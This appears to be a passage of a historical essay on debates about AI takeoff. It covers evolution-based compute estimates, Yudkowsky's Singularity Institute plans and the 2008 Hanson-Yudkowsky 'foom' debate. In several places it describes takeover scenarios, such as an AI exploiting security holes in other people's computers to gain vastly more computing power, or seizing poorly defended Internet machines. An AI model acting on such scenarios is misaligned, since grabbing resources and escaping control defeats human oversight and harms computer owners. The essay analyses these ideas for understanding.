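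Leitl accepted that evolved AI would be opaque, but not that its progress would be slow. An evolved AI doesn't have to understand itself to improve if it can run more evolution on faster hardware. In October 2000 Leitl thought that those who sided with Hanson against explosive growth were "very probably wrong", though he wouldn't bet his life on it. By June 2002 he was less sure, and wrote that nobody knew whether a hard takeoff would happen naturally, and that people could influence when growth started and how fast it was at first. He thought it would most likely happen slightly after 2020, and said he would be surprised if it hadn't happened by 2050.

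### The cost of repeating evolution

Leitl never calculated how much computing his method would take. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated the computing needed to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Most animals with brains are insects, and 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each would have 10^24 neurons in total. Adding other animals brings this to about 10^25. They assumed that the computer would simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

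The cost per neuron depends on how much detail the simulation needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations a second, and a realistic electrical model about 1.2 million. More detail could multiply that by 10,000, while a model that treats groups of neurons together might need a thousandth as much as the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the computer would have to do between 10^31 and 10^44 operations every second. Their own inputs actually give about 10^34 at the low end:

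10^25 neurons × 1 operation per second × 10^9 = 10^34 operations per second

The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10^16 operations per second. At the recent rate of progress, supercomputers would reach about 10^31 after a century, which is still a thousand times too slow for the version that needs the least computation.

An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. A lot of natural selection went into things like fighting parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and often selected against intelligence because brains use so much energy. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and saw no good way to choose between them. The calculation is therefore very weak evidence about whether the method is feasible. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off the most demanding case leaves about 3 × 10^26 operations,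 only a few times more than Anthropic's limit for most of its 2026 models.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

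This is the total for the whole run, so it is close to the corrected low end of the earlier range, about 3 × 10^41. Cotra treated it as the middle of a distribution with a spread of about five orders of magnitude and more weight on lower figures. She used it mainly as a cautious upper estimate for training an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and thought there was only about a 10% chance that more would be needed.

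Her best evidence was AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10^23 operations, fewer than all the animals in her estimate together performed in one second. If AI training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than a tiny jellyfish.

Both estimates could be far too low because of a selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that every intelligent species finds that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. If human-level intelligence appears on only one planet in 10^1000, the few species that reach it still see a history like ours. Repeating Earth's history once in a computer would then almost certainly fail to produce intelligence at that level.

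Abilities that evolved more than once help limit this problem. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system, but both lineages developed memory and tool use. Humans could have existed even if octopuses had never developed these abilities, so they are probably not extraordinarily hard to evolve from such a worm. But nervous systems evolved only once, and so did human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence ruled out many ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve, but that it might still be hard.

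*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects later criticisms of Cotra's figure. The forecaster Ege Erdil argued that selection effects could raise it by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47. Other critics said that Cotra had left out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. One estimate of that computation was too small to affect her total, while another, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, came to 10^60.

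### Trained rather than written

Leitl was right that people wouldn't write a mind by hand. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Their developers write the program that trains them, but their abilities come from billions of parameters that nobody set individually. As he predicted, the developers often can't explain how a network does something. He was also right to expect massively parallel chips, though silicon ones were enough, without the molecular electronics he expected by 2020.

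But these networks learn by gradient descent rather than artificial life. Gradient descent calculates, for every parameter at once, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the network's errors, then adjusts them all slightly. A genetic algorithm has only a score for each candidate, so it finds improvements by trial and error. This difference is a large part of why training can take 10^26 operations rather than 10^41. Cotra noted that anyone who expects to need as much computation as evolution used is expecting a method less efficient than gradient descent.

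The other saving comes from the data, because language models learn from text written by people and so start with the results of human evolution and culture. Leitl's creatures would have had to develop all of that from scratch. Reinforcement learning is closer to his idea, because the model tries things and a test scores the results, but training normally begins with a network that has already learned from human text.

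Yudkowsky was right that blind evolution wastes enormous amounts of computing power and that nobody would need to breed whole AIs to get useful ones. But he was wrong that programmers would have to design the parts of the mind themselves.

Later systems use evolution in a form that neither of them described. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both keep a population of programs and build on the successful ones, but a language model proposes the changes. The model is in effect the mutation function that Leitl was looking for, because it can usually edit a program without breaking it. It learned to do this mostly from human-written code. Thompson needed about 4,100 generations to evolve a tone detector, while the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on real software problems in 80 steps.

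## The Singularity Institute's plan for a small team

Leitl thought a small team with enough machines could evolve an AI. Yudkowsky wanted a small team to write one, and he co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to do it. He hadn't always believed so few people would be enough.

On 18 September 1998, while answering Hanson about the doubling series, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he could have an AI with transhuman scientific ability running within five years. He would need as much computing power as a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project". He thought it would probably take ten years with much less computing power, for which a substantial part of the existing Internet would be enough. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that, an estimate he based on what he called an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology. Asked in effect why he believed any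 of it, he wrote, "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He added that other people might be able to do it too.

The real Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion in 1940s money. By the end of 2000, Yudkowsky was planning for a private research team. He had a more detailed theory to justify this large change in scale, but no working program.

### An industry built on programming tools

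In between, Yudkowsky planned to create a whole industry. He worked out *The Plan to Singularity* in 1999 by starting from a finished seed AI and reasoning backwards to something people could build right away. He thought a mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" on a realistic budget, and that a team working alone would spend everything on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. He therefore wanted to publish the core of the AI as open-source software, so that anyone could use and improve it. His model was the Web, where small teams wrote the basic protocols and the rest of the world supplied the pages.

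Companies would need a reason to join in, so the first product would be AI that made software cheaper to write. Yudkowsky put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, and expected savings there to attract plenty of business. He rejected venture capital because investors would probably insist on owning the design. The project would then have ten paid programmers instead of one paid programmer and a thousand volunteers.

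The plan also depended on the computer industry continuing to make faster chips. In June 1999 Yudkowsky worried that ordinary software no longer needed them and that Intel might stop earning enough to develop them. He proposed "scalable software", which gets better, not just faster, with more computing power. Deep Blue and EURISKO already worked this way, and he wanted word processors and accounting programs to do the same.

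Aicore, the AI itself, would be a general reasoning system that programmers extended one subject at a time by writing a "domdule", short for domain module, for each. A domdule for cash flow, for instance, would represent the accounts, notice simple facts about them, relate those facts to a goal and invent ways to reach it. If Aicore had already learned to look for anomalies in another subject, it could soon learn to look for them in the accounts. The first version would not be able to redesign itself.

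Flare was a planned programming language that would store programs and their data as XML, a text format in which every item carries labels and anyone can add more. Programmers usually keep the reasons for a piece of code in their heads, but in Flare a person or an AI could attach such information to the code, where other programs could use it. When Yudkowsky published the plan, he had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he apologised for "aggravated vaporware".

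The two projects would gradually merge:

| Stage | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Flare Zero | A first version of the language, with 50% to 80% of the intended functions |
| Aicore One | General reasoning, with human-written domdules |
| Flare One and Two | Aicore in the programmer's editing tools, then in the language itself |
| Aicore Two | A worldwide pool in which AIs share useful discoveries |
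| Self-optimising compiler | An AI that can translate any program into fast machine code, including its own |
| Aicore Three | Domdules that learn to work together without human help |
| Elisson | A seed AI |

Yudkowsky doubted that the middle stages would set off a takeoff. He worried that the AIs in the worldwide pool might find all the easy improvements in the first two days and nothing interesting afterwards, much as EURISKO had stalled. He expected even Aicore Three to be superb at optimising code but unable to do scientific research. Elisson would also need a "spark of creativity", and he relied on the design in *Coding a Transhuman AI* to provide it. The plan therefore concentrated on the conventional software and gave the least detail about the most important step.

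Once Elisson looked ready, the institute would run it on its own computers if they were fast enough. Otherwise it would quietly rent a supercomputer for "a few days and a couple of million bucks", or keep working until someone built a better one. Yudkowsky had given up his earlier idea of running the AI across the Internet, mainly because such a public project would invite protests and regulation. He also hoped to have a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement, which he thought a superintelligence could use to develop full molecular manufacturing within a couple of weeks at most.

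### The race against nanotechnology

The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005, though Yudkowsky admitted that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was "a touch unrealistic". He allowed six months to a year for the first release of Flare. Aicore would do something impressive after two or three years and have a substantial number of users after four, which left six years for everything else. He called these times wild guesses.

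He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnological weapons to destroy the world. He compared dates in "CRNS time" (Current Rate No Singularity), which is when a technology would arrive if nobody made a special effort and no other major technology came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010, AI at 2020, and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. Speeding up AI by ten years seemed feasible to him because AI was easy to invest in, but speeding up uploading by thirty years did not.

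In March 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He expected a nanotechnological war before 2015 and thought it could come as early as 2003. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would not have them. But he found it hard to picture how the disaster would unfold, or what nanotechnology could do at each stage.

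A list member who posted as den Otter found the weak step in Yudkowsky's argument. He replied that Yudkowsky was underestimating the danger from superintelligence and overestimating the danger from nanotechnology, and compared the two to "God vs monkeys with fancy toys". His own proposal was hardly more practical, since he wanted to move to Mars and delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself.

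Hurrying makes sense only if a hastily built AI is less dangerous than the war it would prevent. For example, if the chance of a fatal war without AI is 70%, building AI first improves the odds only when the AI has a better than 30% chance of being safe. In his own example in the plan, Yudkowsky compared the chances of nanotechnological war and of a Singularity, without separating good Singularities from bad ones. He doubted that it mattered much whether a superintelligence began as a human or as an AI, and said that people were in no position to be choosy.

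As of December 2026, nobody has built weapons of this kind, and all his dates for them have passed. AI did come before advanced nanotechnology, as he had hoped, but not because of his plan.

### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. The institute's official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the organisation's later name. On 1 September, eight months after publishing the plan, Yudkowsky declared large parts of it obsolete.

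In a note at the top, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. He had reduced the timetable to three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. The institute no longer planned to make the seed AI open source. He thought the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* had shown that a seed AI might need fewer resources than he had believed. If it proved harder than expected, the industry plan remained a fallback.

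Yudkowsky gave another reason for a small team in July 2001. Someone on the list had suggested completing a high-level design, then dividing the work until each piece was simple enough to code. Yudkowsky replied that AI would need "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and that the problem would grow as they tried to solve it. He thought a part-time volunteer might write a clearly separate piece, but outsiders couldn't do the main work. In 1999 he had argued that a mind was too complex for one team, but he now saw that complexity as a reason to keep the main work within one.

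*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* gives the fullest account of the design behind this confidence. In it, Yudkowsky blamed AI's failures on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that explains intelligence. He thought a mind needed many specialised parts that depend on each other. Evolution can't plan ahead, so each part had to evolve for some other purpose before the parts could work together as general intelligence. Programmers could plan all the parts at once, so they could start with a crude but complete mind, and whatever intelligence it had would help them build the next version.

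Yudkowsky accepted that evolution had probably put more design effort into the simpler levels of the brain than a team of reasonable size could manage. But a small team might do the work of a large one if the AI helped to improve itself. At first the AI would improve only small parts of itself, and the programmers would have to supply clear measures of success. As it got better, it could take on larger parts.

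He also expected an important result to attract funding, possibly enough to give the project's AI hundreds of times as much computing power. By comparison, the prefrontal cortex grew about sixfold, relative to the primate norm, in the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. Computers improve sixfold in 3.9 years if their power doubles every eighteen months.

But Yudkowsky wrote that a seed AI gives no benefit until it has some general intelligence, and he called the first functioning system "a heroic feat in itself". The team would have to build that system without the AI's help, so his argument that later progress might take little work didn't apply to this first stage.

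His predictions about the later stages were better. AlphaEvolve works much as he expected an early AI to, relying on people to write the tests that score its output. AI companies have also repeatedly used good results to raise money for more computing power. He was wrong about physics envy, or at least about what it would rule out, since language models get most of their abilities from one general training method.

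### One architect or many

In September 2005 the question of team size came up again on a smaller mailing list for people who wanted to build a seed AI. Justin Corwin moved the discussion to SL4, quoting Michael Wilson, whose view he disagreed with. Wilson had led commercial software projects in Britain.

Wilson thought the first general AI might well be the work of "one mad genius". In ordinary software, a programmer needs to know how to use the other parts but not how they work. He argued that a general AI doesn't divide as neatly and is extremely difficult to explain to others. He had tried designing one with other people and found that this didn't work for anything complicated, at least while the field was so young. The architect could still have a team to write the code and design less important parts.

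Corwin answered that he couldn't think of anyone who had invented the theory behind something so complex and also completed its final design. He gave Google as an example. Two graduate students had the original idea, but they didn't design the cluster of computers it ran on, the file system that held its data, or MapReduce, which processed the data quickly. These systems determined how large Google could grow, in ways its founders hadn't planned. He also thought a person working alone was too likely to make conceptual mistakes, get stuck or avoid the boring problems.

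Wilson accepted a team of programmers, and Corwin thought a whole research centre was neither necessary nor advisable. Their disagreement was about whether more than one person had to design the core.

A large team could still fail. Webmind, a company that tried to build a complete artificial mind, had 50 scientists and engineers at its peak and collapsed in 2001.

The later history of AI supports Wilson in that small teams produced important ideas. Three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, and eight researchers, most of them at Google, designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. But turning such ideas into leading systems has taken specialised chips, huge computing clusters, carefully prepared data and several stages of training. No single architect designed all of these, which supports Corwin.

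Wilson's point about dividing up the work also turned out to matter less than he expected. Nobody fully understands the inside of a trained network, but people can build one without that understanding. One group can prepare the data while another keeps the chips running and a third works on the training method. Dividing the work would have been much harder if people had needed to write the mind by hand, as Wilson, Corwin and Yudkowsky all assumed.

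### Flare and the institute afterwards

Yudkowsky announced the formal launch of Flare on 24 July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin as leader. The Flare Project listed a team of five, with Yudkowsky responsible for specifications and architecture. They had ambitious hopes for the language, and the foreword to the Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) was titled "Earth needs Flare". They had not yet written any code, but the Singularity Institute hoped that the first line would follow in late August.

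The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was a bad sign for the rest of the plan, because Yudkowsky had chosen Flare as the easiest and most conventional project, which he could hand over to somebody else. He had allowed at most a year for its first public release. Flare had since become less important, but it was still the institute's best chance to show that it could finish a large piece of software.

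The private research team was also slow to appear. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute still needed an executive director and bright programmers. He was planning a book on rationality to attract them. Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2005. That winter the investor Peter Thiel led a campaign that matched donations up to $100,000. From 2006 the institute ran annual conferences, and Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on rationality.

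In 1999 Yudkowsky thought that about $10 million would pay for full-time development teams. By 2013 the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was concentrating on the mathematics of making AI safe. It received money on roughly the scale of Yudkowsky's estimate in 2020, when Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant so far. By then it was no longer trying to build a seed AI.

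The institute's management had also been a problem. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published a comment from Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, who largely accepted the complaints about its past competence. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, the director said that the institute needed more people and that its research team had been weakened. These problems make the institute a poor test of Yudkowsky's theory, because a seed AI might have been beyond any small team, or this team might never have been organised well enough to try.

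Between 2000 and 2003, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky also realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. In the earlier plan, his nightmare had been that the institute's directors would lose their nerve when Elisson was almost ready, or insist on adding unworkable rules to it. He wanted the engineers to decide, and saw willingness not to meddle with the AI as a sign of maturity. But if a superintelligence can have almost any goals, directors who lose their nerve may be the last protection people have. In 2023 he campaigned publicly to halt the development of advanced AI.

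### The price of leading AI

The plan's budgets look tiny beside what leading AI costs now. Yudkowsky had trouble finding figures and based his lower estimates partly on the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, which spent $404,000 in 1997. The table compares his budgets with Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, about $4.5 million an hour.

| Budget in the plan | What it would pay for | Time it would last at Anthropic's rate |
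|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Two developers for three years | 4 minutes |
| A couple of million dollars | A few days on a supercomputer | Half an hour |
| About $10 million | Development teams, writers and offices | 2 hours |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Everything up to the Singularity | 1 to 9 days |

Inflation hardly affects the comparison, since prices have only roughly doubled since 2000. It matters more that Anthropic also needs computers to serve its customers, so only part of this money goes into making better models. The growth is also recent, as Anthropic's computing bill for all of 2023 was well within Yudkowsky's top budget. At the fourfold annual growth that Epoch AI measured, the bill for 2025 would have been about $7 billion.

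Staff numbers have grown as well. The institute planned to start with two full-time developers and hoped to have a couple of dozen staff once it had a major sponsor. The leading AI companies each employ thousands of people, though many of them work on products, sales and other work that a secret seed AI project wouldn't need.

Yudkowsky's estimate for the supercomputer was low because he expected to rent it only after programmers had written the AI. Three days on Blue Gene/L, the fastest machine of 2005, would have provided about 7 × 10^19 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 1.5 million times as many operations.

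In several ways, the plan he abandoned in 2000 describes the AI industry of 2026 better than the plan that replaced it. He correctly expected AI to begin as a tool for programmers, bring in money from ordinary businesses and increase the demand for fast chips. He also thought that no single project could pay for building a mind. His main mistake was to expect volunteers to build the core. The companies with the leading models instead raised money from investors and kept their best models private.

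AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have made small teams more capable again. They can do much of the coding and debugging that the plan needed volunteers for. They also suit Wilson's idea of a single architect, because one person can instruct many agents without hiring anyone. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved their own tools, which would once have taken a team of programmers.

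But those agents depended on a language model that somebody else had trained. A small team can rent such a model and build a great deal with it, but would still need the computing power to train a better one. The companies that own the leading models can also run the same agents in far larger numbers. Agents therefore help a small team do more than before without necessarily helping it catch up with those companies.

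A small team might catch up if it found a much better training method. But even with a method a hundred times as efficient as everyone else's, it would need about $100 million a quarter to match what Anthropic could do by spending $10 billion a quarter on training. It would also have to keep the method secret, or its larger rivals would soon use it too. Hanson similarly doubted whether one team could stay ahead of the rest of the world.

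## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, ten years after their argument about sudden jumps, Hanson and Yudkowsky began another argument on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

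Hanson and Yudkowsky settled on a narrower question than in 1998: could one AI project with a small lead grow within weeks or less until it outmatched the rest of the world? Both thought very fast growth was possible. Hanson thought the next great innovation might make the world economy double in a month to a year. But he expected most of the world to speed up together, while Yudkowsky thought a single AI could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky suggested calling this issue "Local vs. Global Takeoff".

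### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the November round with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools improve other tools, and sometimes they form a loop in which A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. UberTool has found a promising set of such tools and plans to spend millions developing them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. When it enters the market, its costs will be so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

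Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need something on the scale of the invention of human brains or industry. He said he would also distrust a company that claimed to have such a thing and still talked about return on investment.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a working system with a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few people have ever understood a new technology so early or so well. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Their tools didn't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

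Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone who found the UberTool story implausible should believe the same story about a small team of AIs.

One answer is that Engelbart's loop could produce only limited gains. Suppose typing, filing and looking things up take a fifth of a programmer's time, and thinking takes the rest. Perfect tools for these tasks would make the programmer only 25% more productive, and the loop would then stop. A seed AI is supposed to improve the thinking. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence against the idea that self-improving tools will always take off, but weaker evidence about AI. Hanson's point about small insights still applies,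 since a seed AI would also need thousands of them, and would have to find them without a large community or get them from one.

### Leaks and trade

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They are smaller when competitors can copy each other, or when they share standards or need each other's products. He found the history encouraging. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less inequality between competitors, mainly because information leaked more easily.

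Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. He thought differences in recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term.

Humans are an awkward case for Hanson because they did leave other species behind. He attributed this to the barrier between species, which kept early humans from passing useful genes to chimpanzees, so better brains spread only as humans spread. But people can copy each other's ideas, which has limited how far any group gets ahead. He asked what would stop AIs from copying each other in the same way, and why an unfriendly AI would go to war for things it could get by trading.

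Yudkowsky replied that the important improvements would be to the AI's own mind. Even if several AIs traded such improvements, a person couldn't install a better algorithm in their cortex. He also thought AI projects would share less with each other than Engelbart had with other scientists, especially if they had different values and each hoped to be first to a decisive prize. He added that an AI that took over all the poorly defended computers on the Internet could then defend them against other AIs.

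The point about people is a good reason to worry about AI, but it doesn't settle whether a single project could outmatch the world. If many AIs share their improvements, humans may lose out without any project doing so. To outmatch the world, a project has to keep its improvements to itself, and AI companies have found this difficult. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and rivals built their own models on it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. These actors had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

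Hanson was therefore right about leaks, but he had thought they were a good sign. Christiano regards them as a danger, because if a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead.

### Content and architecture

The argument about leaks rested on a disagreement about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought it was mostly content, the huge number of things the mind knows and knows how to do. He thought architecture, the general design by which it learns and reasons, mattered less, and he expected few big insights about it. In his view, a project with a better architecture would still have to collect the content, which would take time and plenty of outside help. He titled one of his posts "I Heart Cyc", after Lenat's database of common sense.

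Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't fear Cyc even on a computer the size of the Moon. He thought that no amount of content or computing power would help a program without the right architecture, and that a program that had it could acquire content quickly.

One reader, posting as luzr, made a better prediction than either Hanson or Yudkowsky, and it is a fair description of a language model. Luzr expected the code of a working AI to be fairly small and already well optimised by people, while the mind itself would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients and connections. Such an AI would gain little from rewriting its code and might understand its own network no better than we understand our brains, but it could still build a better successor.

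Language models support Hanson's view that content is important. But he expected content to be slow to acquire and move around, whereas a developer can train a model on much of the world's writing in months, and anyone with the finished file can copy all of its content at once. The need for content is therefore less of a barrier to one project suddenly taking the lead than Hanson thought, and the leader's content is also easier to steal.

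### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky thought that four kinds of process could make progress speed up suddenly:

- In a cascade, one development makes others possible, as when one change to the brain makes further changes useful.
- A cycle is a cascade that repeats the same step, such as a nuclear chain reaction.
- An insight reveals a pattern that makes a search much shorter. Deep Blue searched through chess moves by brute force, while Kasparov understood enough about chess to ignore nearly all of them.
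- In recursion, a process improves itself, so each gain helps to produce the next.

Yudkowsky compared recursion to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 5% a year, someone who sets the interest aside has 3.5 times the original sum after fifty years, while someone who uses it to buy more bonds has 11.5 times the original sum. Reinvestment alone produces only ordinary exponential growth. A foom would require the interest rate itself to rise, which he expected to happen once the AI became better at AI research.

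Yudkowsky also described how extra hardware could restart an AI that had almost stalled. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then exploits security holes in other people's computers to gain 10,000 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky guessed that this might make the AI only ten times as fast, cutting the fifty years to five. To cut the time to weeks, each improvement would also have to make the next one easier. He thought this more likely after the expansion, because any improvement to the code would then apply to 10,000 times as much hardware.

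Yudkowsky expected the real foom when the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. His suggested test was whether the AI could rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. A reader pointed out that if nothing dramatic happens before then, people might have years or even decades of warning.

Yudkowsky based his argument on a theory of history, which developed his 1998 point that neither evolution nor human intelligence redesigns itself. In 2008 he added that a few inventions, such as sex and writing, had changed the design process itself, and that development had sped up afterwards. In a self-improving AI, he argued, every part of that process would be open to change.

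Hanson tried to test this theory. If it was right, he wrote, the largest increases in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. But humans, farming and industry had sped up growth by similar amounts. Writing appeared around the same time as farming but didn't cause it, since few people could write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He thought industry came from networks of specialists, not from a scientific way of thinking, which had appeared many times before without much effect.

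Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and later argued that growth in numbers is a poor measure of better design. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more energy, the same supply of rabbits may support fewer wolves. This is true, but it leaves Yudkowsky's theory without a historical test. Hanson had already asked why anyone should expect a change in the design process to speed things up in future if such changes don't explain when things sped up in the past.

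### The Chicago pile

Yudkowsky's main example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, which he describes most fully in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. Adding bricks raised k because neutrons had more uranium to hit before they escaped. Rods covered in cadmium lowered k by absorbing neutrons.

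The team pulled out the last rod in six-inch steps. Each time, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off, because k was still below 1. Then Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the reaction would keep growing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000 times. Anyone who had only watched the earlier steps would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky used this example to argue that gradual progress in AI could also cross a threshold and produce a sudden change.

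The speed of the pile's reaction depended on both k and how quickly the neutrons came out. About 0.6% of them came out late, from fragments that took time to break down. Without these, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so its growth was limited by how slowly they came out. If the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Similarly, an AI that needs new chips to keep improving can grow only as fast as factories make them, however fast it thinks. An AI that can keep improving just by rewriting its software is like a bomb, in which prompt neutrons alone are enough to make the reaction grow.

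The comparison fails in other ways. A constant k gives steady exponential growth, like compound interest, so the pile is no evidence that growth would accelerate. Each uranium atom is also as easy to split as the next, whereas Hanson expected an AI to use up its easy improvements first, which would lower k. But Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI could be harder to restrain than the pile, because it might look for ways around whatever was holding it back, whereas uranium bricks don't push the cadmium rod back out.

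The analogy to a nuclear pile doesn't help at all with the question of whether takeoff would be local. Neutrons that escape a pile are lost to the reaction, whereas an AI company whose ideas leak still has them, and so do its rivals.

### Measuring returns on thought

In 1998 Yudkowsky had refused to draw Hanson a graph, and in 2008 he still doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff. By 2013 he wanted to frame the debate in terms of quantities. He thought the most important was the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intelligence to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind. The return is how much extra intelligence it gains by doing so, and therefore how much it has for the next round.

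He described three cases:

| Return | Yudkowsky's name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann are possible, but millions of them achieve little more than one |
| k slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AI gradually does more of the world's thinking, and growth speeds up slowly enough for people to react |
| Prompt k far above 1 | Intelligence explosion | One AI improves its software or gets far more hardware, then develops nanotechnology before others can respond |

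In the fizzle scenario, the gain grows only with the logarithm of the effort. If a million units of work yield a gain of 6, adding those 6 units to the next round raises the gain to about 6.000003, so reinvesting is pointless. Yudkowsky said the combustion view was roughly Hanson's, though Hanson hadn't confirmed this.

Yudkowsky based his argument for an intelligence explosion on human evolution. It didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain doesn't seem to get exponentially harder, at least up to our level. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The argument is also about natural selection improving brains, and an AI developer might run out of good ideas at a different point.

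The paper gave no measured value for the return. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed curves and say which historical observations would prove them wrong. This was close to what Hanson had been asking him for since 1998.

### Chimpanzees and people

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees became the best-known argument for a sudden jump in AI ability. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and their brains have much the same parts, although a human brain is about four times as large. But only humans have built farms, cities and spacecraft. Yudkowsky took this as a hint that a few final changes to a mind's design can take it from fairly good to astonishing, and that the same might happen with an AI.

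In 2008 he called it only a light suggestion. The two species separated long enough ago for a good deal of complex evolution, so the difference between them might be the sum of many changes. Human achievements also depend on culture. People had essentially modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they built a city, and nobody raised alone in a forest would invent writing and metalwork. So much of the gap developed slowly, after those brains had evolved.

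Ten years later, Christiano gave a different reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody builds the worse version first. In his view, evolution only seems to be a counterexample because it was selecting for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to dominate the world. When a process steadily improves one thing, other things can change abruptly as side effects. AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should notice and build the AI equivalent of a halfway-human chimpanzee. That system should already be changing the world before anyone builds a superintelligence.

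In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay online. Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter what evolution selected for. Natural selection had favoured ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. He concluded that a small change in design can produce a huge increase in general ability, whoever makes the change and for whatever reason. He also denied that 95% of the technology gives even 10% of the effect. As examples, he said that no chimpanzee had got a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that he couldn't think of an earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and had reached a tenth of Amazon's stock-market value.

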